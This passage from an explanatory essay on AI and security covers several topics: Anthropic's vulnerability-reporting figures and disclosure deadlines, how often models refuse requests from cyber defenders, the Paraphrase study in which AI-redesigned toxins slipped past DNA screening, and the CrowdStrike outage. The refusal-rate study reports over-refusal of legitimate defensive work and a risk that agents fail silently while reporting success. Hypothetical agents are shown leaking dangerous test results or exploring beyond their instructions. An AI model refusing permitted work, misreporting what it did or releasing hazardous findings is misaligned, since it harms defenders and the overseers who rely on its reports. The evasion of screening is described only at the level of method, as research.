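| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The May figures for reviewed and confirmed findings cover only flaws that the model had rated high or critical, while the other rows cover every severity. The reported flaws are not a subset of the confirmed ones, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports in November had gone straight to maintainers without an outside firm's check. Some maintainers had asked for these unchecked reports, which Anthropic warns may include false positives.

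Between the two dates, the number of reports rose by 3,491, or about 21 a day, and the number of known patches rose by 532, or about 3 a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. The true gap is uncertain because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the total number of reports was lower in November than in October because the company had removed many duplicates.

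Outsiders can check only part of this. About five months into the programme, Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained about the May figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, writing that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. Once the description is public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. However, the hash doesn't show that an unpublished flaw is real or serious.

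### Coordinated disclosure

Anthropic withholds the details because it follows coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before telling the public. The usual limit has been 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry, and the wait after a patch gives users time to install it.

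The practice works well when flaws arrive slowly. During earlier work on Firefox, Claude produced fifty more crashing inputs while Anthropic's researchers validated and submitted one flaw. By May, some open-source maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports. A high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and the maintainers were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports from elsewhere.

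If Anthropic slows down, known flaws stay open for longer, and somebody else may find them. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck, the company Garrity writes for, also found that a group called AISLE had discovered a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. These rediscoveries came to light because somebody fixed the flaws. An attacker who found one would have kept quiet, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how often attackers find the same flaws.

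In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a cut in the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is moving more slowly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, it will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It will also apply one deadline to every flaw, because it thinks a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it.

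Both teams argue that AI has made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and that private reports therefore don't stay private for long. Commenting on Project Zero's change in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually burn out and give up. Both concerns seem right. A shorter deadline protects users if it speeds up repair, but if maintainers are already working as fast as they can, it only lets attackers read about an unfixed flaw sooner.

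Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* contains measures to soften this. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days, and Anthropic tries to agree on a pace before sending a project many reports. It also includes a suggested patch when it has one, though the studies of AI-written patches give maintainers good reason to check it carefully. The target is 7 days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

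### What a published fix gives away

When an open-source program gets a security fix, anyone can see which code was faulty, including attackers looking for a way into computers that don't have the fix yet. Turning a fix into an attack used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks for each flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did this much faster and without human help, starting from public references to the flaw and its fix.

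Maintainers have released the 629 patches in Anthropic's November count, but each patch protects only the users who install it. A hospital may be able to update its appointment software overnight, but a scanner may have to wait weeks for its manufacturer to test the update. During that time, the hospital may be in more danger than before the fix came out.

Under its new policy, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. This helps less than it used to, because the fix is public from the first day and a capable model can work out much of the missing detail from it. Keeping the fix secret for longer would leave everyone exposed if someone else found the flaw. Installing fixes faster is the better remedy, and Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates and fixes that don't require a restart. They also advise organisations to plan for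 software that its developers no longer support, which may have no fix available.

### Trusting the model with what it finds

False reports demand little alignment, because each one costs the engineer only some wasted work and her crash test catches nearly all of them.

A true report that the model sends to an outsider is much more dangerous. To apply the formula from the first section, suppose that the model writes 100 reports, that the tolerated loss is 10, and that one such message causes a loss of 100, because every organisation that runs the program is exposed. The crash test doesn't help, since the report is correct. With nothing to stop the message, the tolerable rate is 10 / (100 × 1 × 100) = 0.1%, or one report in 1,000. If a sealed container stops 99 such messages in 100, the rate rises to 10%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that flaw-finding demands little alignment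 when the model can contact only the engineer, and much more when it has free access to the internet.

The loss from a leak shrinks as users install the fix, so faster repair lowers the alignment the task demands. A large store of confirmed, unfixed flaws raises it, because a single leak could expose thousands of them. Keeping the model in a container doesn't stop people who read its reports from misusing them, or customers from asking it for flaws to use in an attack. Developers try to control that risk by choosing who may use the model.

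### Limiting who gets the capability

Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to the model. Its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and said that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would also get access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Since most of the world runs these organisations' software, their fixes also protect people who never use the model. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that the new members included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications.

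*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main concern about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find them. Opus 4.6, which was already on general release, could find serious flaws almost everywhere Anthropic looked. But when Anthropic tested whether it could turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its defences.

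OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers for approved defenders. Morris explains in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* that the Blue tier provides the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work. The Red tier provides specialised models for riskier research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI designed to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI also distributes its models through security companies that protect other organisations, as it announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

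Anthropic has since moved towards a similar arrangement. On 6 October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who apply and qualify, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. According to Cycode, a software-security company that joined the scheme, verification can unlock dangerous requests with a clear defensive use, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. Cycode says Anthropic's safeguards still block requests with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, for everyone.

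Everyone else has to use the public models, which refuse many advanced security requests. These models usually can't verify who is asking, so they have to judge requests by their wording, and defenders use many of the same words as attackers.

### What refusals cost defenders

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse requests from cyber defenders. They examined how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (tightening a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% for analysing malicious software and zero for reading logs.

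The models refused more often when a prompt mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these prompts and 11.6% of the others. If the prompt also contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", the refusal rate reached 50%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often make them falsely. When they rewrote the prompts to remove the claim, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may have come from asking again, since a model's answers vary.

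The exact refusal rates are doubtful. An automatic detector looked for phrases such as "I can't help", and in a sample of 200 answers it counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The detector flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample was evidently unusual, and it is hard to say how far the main figures overstate refusals. Some refusals were also not clearly mistakes. One refused prompt asked for a tool to try default passwords on every web application on a network, supposedly to train a competition team, but an attacker could have sent the same request.

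All three models date from 2024, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates from leading models. Refusals could matter more as defenders hand work to autonomous agents. A person can rephrase a refused question, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail silently and report the job as done.

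### The dispute over restricted access

The case for restriction is that an attack might require little skill. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. The researchers expect such models to favour defenders in the long run, as happened with fuzzing tools, which also worried people at first. But they think attackers could gain in the meantime if developers release the models carelessly. Restriction gives the makers of important software a head start, though possibly a short one, since Anthropic said in May that models with similar skills would soon be more widely available.

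CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as objecting that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But OpenAI's own programme still requires approval for the riskiest work, so OpenAI and Anthropic differ less than this suggests. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A small hospital is unlikely to get access that way. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks and nonprofits, which should help if they have staff who can use it.

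Restricted access can also keep the findings from people who need them. Financial regulators, most of whom were outside the programme, pressed for members to share what they found, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Anthropic loosened the confidentiality agreements in May. According to Tech Brew, its spokeswoman said the partners had originally asked for the agreements.

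The repair figures suggest that wider access would help organisations that control their own code much more than other defenders, because these organisations can fix the flaws they find. Anthropic says that its business customers used a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The comparison is loose because the flaws may have differed in difficulty, but a difference in this direction is plausible. The hospital could use a better model to fix its own scripts and settings. For flaws in its operating system, it would still have to wait for the supplier, which might already have received several reports of the same bug.

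More repair labour would help whichever side is right about access. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in usage credits for fixing open-source software and securing critical infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI's Patch the Planet provides engineers as well as software. TestingCatalog reports that engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check the findings, remove duplicates and write patches, so volunteer maintainers receive a proposed fix to review and don't have to investigate the bug themselves.

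## Testing DNA-order screening with AI-designed proteins: who may hold the results

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies that make it from scratch. DNA can carry instructions for a toxin or part of a virus, so many suppliers screen their orders. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes the usual procedure. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. Staff also check who the customer is and whether the stated research is plausible. The comparison depends partly on dangerous sequences resembling ones already in the databases.

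In late 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, began to test whether AI could break that assumption. AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence changes greatly but its shape, and perhaps its effect, stays the same. The resulting study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* in October 2025 and is better known as the Paraphrase Project. Its co-authors include staff of a DNA supplier and of a company that makes screening software. Like a search for software flaws, the study produced both a fix and material that an attacker would want.

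### What the project tested

In the first test, researchers used AI tools to rewrite a single well-known toxin thousands of times. They sent the results, only as data, to DNA suppliers to run through their screening software. In a Microsoft podcast, Horvitz says that thousands of the variants passed undetected at two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, tested 10,000 versions on it. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (The Tech, 2025) reports that these versions got through the screening easily.

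The developers found they could update their software to catch the rewritten toxin. But an update that worked for one toxin might fail for others, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins. Of these, 62 were toxins under export controls or of similar concern, and 10 were viral proteins, which often have several functions and tightly constrained shapes. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports a total of roughly 76,000 redesigned versions.

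Most of those designs may be harmless, because changing a protein often stops it from working. The team could not directly tell which ones would work, so it used software to predict each protein's shape, then scored each design on the prediction's confidence level and how closely the shape matched the original. Designs that scored well on both were the most likely to do harm, so they were the most important to flag. Wittmann says in the podcast that the original programs varied in how many of these they caught, and in some cases flagged barely any. The updated programs flagged more. Science News reports that the software had caught nearly all the proteins in their original forms, and that after the updates it still missed about 3% of the variants.

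Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs, caught or missed, would be toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that laboratory work would be an important reality check, but that treaties against developing biological weapons might forbid it. Anyone with the screening software can easily check whether it flags a sequence, but the danger of a missed sequence may have to remain an estimate.

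That estimate could be too high. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University calls the risk serious but says that getting from a sequence to a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the designs might be impractical to make. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire, also quoted there, thinks the finding is something to be aware of but not alarmed about.

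### From private warning to publication

Horvitz took an early paper on the first toxin to a workshop on AI and protein design. The Tech reports that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told him he probably didn't want to distribute it. The team then followed a practice from software security by telling a few trusted people, setting up a response group with suppliers and software makers, and keeping the weakness confidential while they worked on a fix.

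Around July 2024, the team disclosed the weakness and the fix to members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the suppliers' industry group. The team released a public preprint in December 2024 and the full paper ten months later. Suppliers outside the response group therefore waited most of a year, much longer than the 30 to 90 days software developers now usually get before a flaw becomes public.

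Waiting was probably less risky here than it would have been with software, because few people seem to be trying to order dangerous DNA. James Diggans, Twist's head of policy and biosecurity and a co-author of the study, told WBHM that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. That count excludes any orders the screening software missed. Even so, nothing comparable to the constant attacks on software companies has come to light in DNA synthesis.

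Deciding what to publish was harder than settling on the fix. Some of the experts the team consulted thought nobody should ever share such information because an engineered pathogen could do so much damage, while others thought nobody could build defences without that information. The team chose to withhold the sensitive details. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz says the reviewers wanted some of the details the team had withheld.

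Urbina and colleagues faced a similar choice in 2022, when they reported that a drug-discovery model had generated 40,000 molecules with the properties of nerve agents in less than six hours. According to WBHM, they published the result as a warning but withheld the chemical structures. Withholding the structures protects them but leaves other scientists with little to check or build on.

### Who decides on access

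The Paraphrase team gave the decision to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a co-author, explains in the podcast that the team decided what to restrict by asking whether publishing each kind of material would add anything to what a malicious person could already do with public tools. A lot of the material would not, and the *Science* paper contains much more data than the preprint did.

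The team restricted the redesigned sequences, the same set with a record of which sequences the screening software flagged, and the code. Access to the sequences would save an attacker the work of producing them, and the code would give someone the whole process ready-made.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) sets out the procedure. Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign a usage agreement that includes a promise not to share the material. IBBIS may release material once the risk subsides, and the arrangement includes a way to transfer its role if it closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely.

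Alexanian wants most applicants to succeed. The requirements should be fairly easy to meet for anyone with a reason to see the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply. This makes the scheme more open than a secret committee, but Microsoft funds it and someone from IBBIS helped to write the paper, so IBBIS isn't fully independent of the team whose work it guards. Once the file is on a user's computer, the usage agreement also relies on that user's good faith and security.

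Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. David Relman of Stanford University called the study laudable but told WBHM that it left him wondering what anyone should do about the larger problem. Casadevall also approved, and asked which vulnerabilities were still unknown. Neither seems to have objected to withholding the data. Beal worried instead that people would overreact and try to shut everything down.

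### Proposals and rules since the study

IBBIS controls one team's results, but the AI tools the team used were public, so someone with enough skill could produce similar designs without asking IBBIS. More recent proposals would apply restrictions earlier. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, propose controlling who can use the tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) explains that Carter and Butchello's framework would make access depend on how risky each tool is, and compares it with a policy paper in *Science* on governing biological data. Such controls could prevent more harm than guarding one dataset, but they would burden many more people, most of whom want to design medicines or enzymes.

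US rules have focused on companies that sell DNA. Diggans describes 2023 guidance that asks firms throughout the biotechnology supply chain to make sure their customers are legitimate. A 2024 framework would let federal research money go only to DNA suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, welcomed it as a way to make dangerous genetic material harder to obtain. The government was still rewriting the 2024 framework when the *Science* paper came out that October. ChannelLife reports that Microsoft has since used the Paraphrase Project to argue for stricter screening.

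Rules about selling DNA don't settle what a tester should record after finding a gap in the screening, or who should see that record. The Paraphrase team had to decide both for itself.

### Three properties of a dangerous result

The Paraphrase material shows why "dual-use" is too coarse a label for ranking tasks. Results differ in how useful they are to an attacker, how long they stay useful, and how many people they must be shared with before they protect anyone.

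How much the redesigned sequences would help an attacker depends on who the attacker is. The Course Correct, a blog about emerging technologies, makes this point about the balance between offence and defence, which it defines as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's. In its example, seizing half of a mountainous country costs the invader three times as much as the defence costs, but seizing all of it costs the same as the defence. Each ratio applies to one attacker with one aim, so neither describes mountain warfare in general. Likewise, a government weapons laboratory would probably gain little from the redesigned sequences because its scientists could make their own. An amateur would get more help with the design but would still face the practical obstacles Krasnogor describes.

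A record of which designs passed screening is more useful to an attacker than the designs alone. If updated software misses 3% of designs, the software would flag an attacker who picked one at random about 97 times in 100. An attacker who knew which designs that software missed could avoid detection on the first attempt. Alexanian thinks the sequences alone might make an attacker's life "a bit easier", and that the sequences with their results might make it "quite a bit easier".

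How long the material stays useful also varies. A software flaw loses most of its value once users have installed the fix. A record of what the old screening software missed likewise loses value as suppliers update, but the designs that the new software misses stay useful until the next update. If one of those designs is toxic, it will remain toxic even after that update. Doctors might eventually have an antidote or a vaccine, but developing one would take much longer than fixing software.

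The fix may not last. Alexanian says "the clock is ticking down" on the current approach, because AI tools are getting better at designing proteins that do a particular job without looking much like natural ones. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that screening should therefore predict what a protein does, starting with toxins, the most tractable case. The paper describes this as feasible because working proteins must satisfy physical and chemical constraints that a model could learn. In July 2026, much of the Paraphrase team returned to the subject in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Until better screening arrives, the code could remain useful to an attacker even after any particular list of designs is out of date.

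Many suppliers have to install the fix before it protects anyone, because a determined buyer can try another company. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. A supplier needs only the updated software, so the team could distribute the fix widely and share the sequences only with the much smaller number of people who build and test screening tools. Maintainers of open-source software can't separate a fix from the sensitive details so easily, because the published fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

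| Restricted material | Help to an attacker | When it loses value | Who needs it for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned sequences | Some | When screening reliably catches such designs | People who build or test screening software |
| Sequences with screening results | More | Partly when suppliers update, but designs still missed remain useful | People repairing a particular program |
| Code | Possibly a great deal | When screening can cope with the whole method | People reproducing the study or building new defences |

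The second column follows Alexanian's account, and the other two are inferences from how the material works.

Sharing a file is riskier the longer the file stays dangerous, because each holder has more time to leak it. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of leaking the file in any year, independently of the others. With five holders, the chance of a leak is about 5% within one year and 40% within ten. With a hundred holders, it is about 63% within one year. A small circle of trusted people therefore offers limited protection for a file that stays dangerous for decades. If the file becomes harmless after a year, only the 5% risk from that first year matters for the five holders.

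### Security and alignment

One could argue that the question of who may hold the results has little to do with alignment. A perfectly aligned AI given the same task would have produced the same restricted sequences, and they would be just as dangerous if a thief copied them from a server. On this view, dual-use knowledge calls for locks, background checks and access committees, and does not belong in a ranking by alignment. Wittmann comes close to this view in the podcast when he says, "There is no bad protein. It's just a protein." He wants safeguards to apply to the whole system around the design tools more than to the tools themselves.

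That is correct about a file that already exists, but less convincing about how the file is created, because somebody has to decide what goes into it. In the Paraphrase Project, the researchers made those decisions, and the design tools only produced what they asked for. A DNA supplier could instead give the whole job to an AI agent and tell it to find what the company's screening software misses.

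The agent first has to decide how far to explore. It could stop once it has enough examples for the developers to understand the gap, or keep looking for the designs most likely to be both toxic and undetected, which would make its report more impressive but far more dangerous. During the search, it might also find a weakness its instructions don't cover, perhaps in another company's software, and have to decide whether to investigate.

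The agent also chooses what to keep. A log of every sequence and its result would help an engineer reproduce the test. A count of the misses, with a few examples, might be enough to fix the problem and would give a thief much less. The agent then has to decide what to report and to whom. It could send the full results to the engineer in charge, post them where all the staff can read them, or give them to another AI agent that asks for test data.

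Excessive caution can also do harm. *Science* rejected the Paraphrase team's first paper for being too vague, and an agent that described a serious gap too vaguely would leave the supplier unable to close it. A well-aligned agent would give the engineer what she needs and include as little other dangerous detail as possible. Two equally skilled agents with the same instructions could therefore leave very different files, so the objection's assumption that alignment wouldn't change the file is wrong whenever the agent has this much freedom.

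The supplier can use rules to limit some of the agent's freedom. It might restrict the search to certain proteins, forbid the agent to contact anyone except the engineer, and have a separate program delete the sequences after each test. If the agent could report only the number of misses, its aims would matter much less, because it could hardly hide a useful sequence in a number. But the engineer would then learn that her software had a gap without learning enough to close it. To get help with the repair, she would have to let the agent report some examples, and its choice of examples would matter again.

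Rules also have to anticipate the situations the agent will meet. The Paraphrase team consulted governments, biosecurity organisations and technical experts and still received contradictory advice about what to share, so a supplier is unlikely to settle the question in a page of instructions. When the instructions don't cover a situation, following set objectives isn't enough, and the agent needs some understanding of why its overseers want the material kept private.

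A small extension of the earlier formula separates the two sources of risk. Let s be the chance that the file leaks through theft or human carelessness, and a the chance that the agent itself releases it. If L is the loss from a leak, the expected loss is about L(s + a) when both chances are small. For that to stay within the tolerated loss T, the agent's share can be at most

a = T/L − s

Suppose that T is 10 and that ordinary security leaves a 2% chance of a leak. If a leak would cause a loss of 200, the agent can have at most a 3% chance of releasing the file. If the loss would be 400, the limit falls to 0.5%, so the agent must be more aligned to handle the more dangerous file, even though the thieves are no more skilful. At a loss of 500, the limit is zero, because the expected loss from theft alone equals T. Above 500, even a perfectly aligned agent shouldn't create the file unless the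 supplier improves its security or the agent can do the job with less dangerous examples.

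## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024: privilege and reversibility

A program with deep access to a computer can do serious harm when it goes wrong, even if its makers meant well. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world with a routine update to its protective software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were widespread despite that small share, because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services, including hospitals.

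AI misalignment played no part in the outage. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the faulty update, the AI models in its software were separate from that update, and nobody had attacked the company. The case therefore gives an idea of how much loss software with privileged access can cause when nobody intends harm.

### The missing 21st value

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to detect and block attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company updates these sensors in two ways. It releases new versions, which can contain new code, and between versions it sends out small files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour. The rules let the company respond to new kinds of attack without rewriting the sensor.

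In February 2024, a new version of the sensor introduced rules about named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to pass data to each other. A definitions file listed 21 pieces of information that each rule could test, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mismatch did no harm at first. Every early rule had a wildcard in its 21st field that matched any value, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in that field.

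Before the release, a program called the Content Validator checked the new rules against the definitions file. The file listed 21 fields and the rules used 21, so they passed. Sensors then downloaded the rules. The next time Windows notified a sensor about a named pipe, the code that applies the rules looked up the 21st entry in a list of only 20, without first checking the list's length. The sensor took the data past the end of the list, treated it as a memory address, and tried to read from there. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed.

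Earlier tests missed the problem because all 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that the company relied on its March tests, the validator, and the success of four earlier releases of these rules. Those releases were weak evidence because none used the faulty field.

Most of this account comes from CrowdStrike, which had a strong interest in how people saw the outage. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) supports part of it. Microsoft examined crash reports from customers' machines and found the same invalid read in CrowdStrike's software, but did not trace how the rule file caused it.

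### Why the whole computer stopped

The faulty part of the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where Windows can close one that crashes and leave the rest running. Windows can't do this with kernel code, so a single bad memory read stopped the whole machine.

Security companies accept this risk because kernel software can monitor every program that starts and every file that changes, and can block an action before it happens. It can also load early enough to catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs do. It may be faster, and it is harder for attackers to switch off. Sophos, another security company, uses five kernel drivers (programs that run inside the kernel), one of which is a type that Windows requires from any company that wants to register its product as an antivirus.

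CrowdStrike points out that the July file contained configuration data and no code. That distinction gave little protection, because kernel code read the data and acted on it. The distinction also affected testing, since Microsoft's certification programme tests each new sensor version with the rule files current at the time and can't cover files that CrowdStrike writes afterwards.

Security engineers usually try to follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access its task requires. CrowdStrike meant the July update to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Gathering data about named pipes doesn't require the power to crash a computer, and the update's rules had that power only because the sensor interpreted them in the kernel.

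### Withdrawing the file and repairing the machines

CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected any machine that hadn't yet connected, but the machines that had crashed still had the file on their disks. When somebody restarted one, the sensor loaded early and read the bad file again.

A restarted machine could recover by itself if it downloaded the corrected file before the next crash. CrowdStrike recommended using a wired network, which would connect faster than Wi-Fi. If the machine crashed first, somebody had to start it in Safe Mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, then delete the faulty file and restart. Microsoft's disk encryption, BitLocker, which protects the data on a stolen laptop, slowed the repair because they might need a recovery key first.

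Compared with the week before the update, over 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online by the evening of 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. That was almost 11 days after the release, about 200 times as long as CrowdStrike took to withdraw the update. The percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in service must have been lower on both dates.

*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the outage at ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina, and the work of repairing it. ECU Health recorded 8,647 crashes, affecting about 60% of its roughly 14,500 devices. The first reports came in at 1:30 a.m., three minutes after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file, so staff had no chance to stop the update. One or two restarts fixed most of the machines, but staff had to repair 729 by hand. ECU Health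 closed its last command centre about 30 hours after the first reports.

Those 729 machines are about 8% of the number of crashes. If 8% of the 8.5 million machines worldwide needed a visit, and each visit took 20 minutes, the repairs would have taken roughly 230,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 110 people. This estimate is rough because the 20 minutes is a guess and one hospital system may not be typical. It also leaves out the people who answered calls and wrote instructions. Microsoft alone assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery (Microsoft, 2024).

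About 700 of ECU Health's servers, which deliver applications including patient records, load a clean copy of their software at every restart, so restarting was enough to repair them once the corrected file was available. Servers that kept their own copy of the software needed the same manual work as desktop computers. The hospital was also lucky that few people were working at the time, so many of the application servers were idle and escaped the crash, and the records system stayed up.

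Repairing a computer doesn't undo everything that happened while it was down. Dennis and colleagues say that ECU Health kept operating with little disruption, but that staff at some workstations couldn't see scans or laboratory results in time, which added to delays in diagnosis and treatment. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruption at 759 (34%) of 2,232 US hospitals, based on scans of their systems from the internet. Hospitals restored 321 services (58.1%) within 6 hours, but 43 (7.8%) were down for more than 48 hours. The scans probably missed some trouble inside the hospitals, such as a ward whose desktop computers had all crashed.

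A faulty update in 2026 was much easier to reverse. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that Microsoft's antivirus, Defender, wrongly flagged two digital certificates as malicious software and removed them. Windows uses these certificates to determine which websites and programs to trust. The next update restored them. Like CrowdStrike's sensor, Defender had malfunctioned on each affected computer, but this time the computers kept running and could receive the correction.

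An action is therefore easier to reverse if it leaves the means of repair working. In the hospital example, if the AI wrongly locks a nurse's account, the engineer can unlock it in a minute. If it also locks the engineer's account, she may have nowhere to enter the command that unlocks accounts.

### Staged release and work outside the kernel

CrowdStrike added the missing length check within a week and corrected the number of values the sensor supplies. It also changed the validator, added tests that use a specific value in every field, and began testing each new rule before release. These changes address one type of mistake well, and the testing should catch some others.

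CrowdStrike's change to how it releases rules covers a wider range of mistakes. In a staged release, a company first sends an update to a small test group and watches for crashes and false alarms. If all goes well, it moves on to larger groups, called rings, and waits after each step to collect more data. If something goes wrong, it can stop and roll the machines back to the earlier version. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor this way, but not rule files. A small test group would almost certainly have exposed the July fault, since it crashed machines at the next pipe event. Some machines would still have needed repair by hand, but far fewer.

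Customers can now also choose when and where to install new rules. They could already keep the sensor one or two versions behind, but that offered little protection in July, because the rule file went to machines running any version from February onwards. A hospital can now install new rules on its office computers first and on those in its operating theatres later. It needs staff to make these choices, and the theatre computers lack the latest protection until they receive the new rules.

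Microsoft (2024) responded first with Quick Machine Recovery, which is meant to let administrators repair a computer that won't start without visiting it. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025) requires security companies to release updates gradually, in deployment rings, and monitor the results. Microsoft also began a private trial of a way for security products to run outside the kernel.

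That system, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available in November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* explains that security products can run in user mode while Windows notifies them of relevant events and blocks actions at their request. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has ways to recover. CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in Falcon in early 2027, and Microsoft plans a preview version of Defender for the same quarter.

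IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel protection, which suggests that the company will keep its drivers for now. Microsoft's list for the first release covers files, running programs, the Windows registry (a store of settings) and an internal component called the Object Manager. It doesn't include network traffic, which two of Sophos's drivers intercept.

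### How the changes lower the trust required

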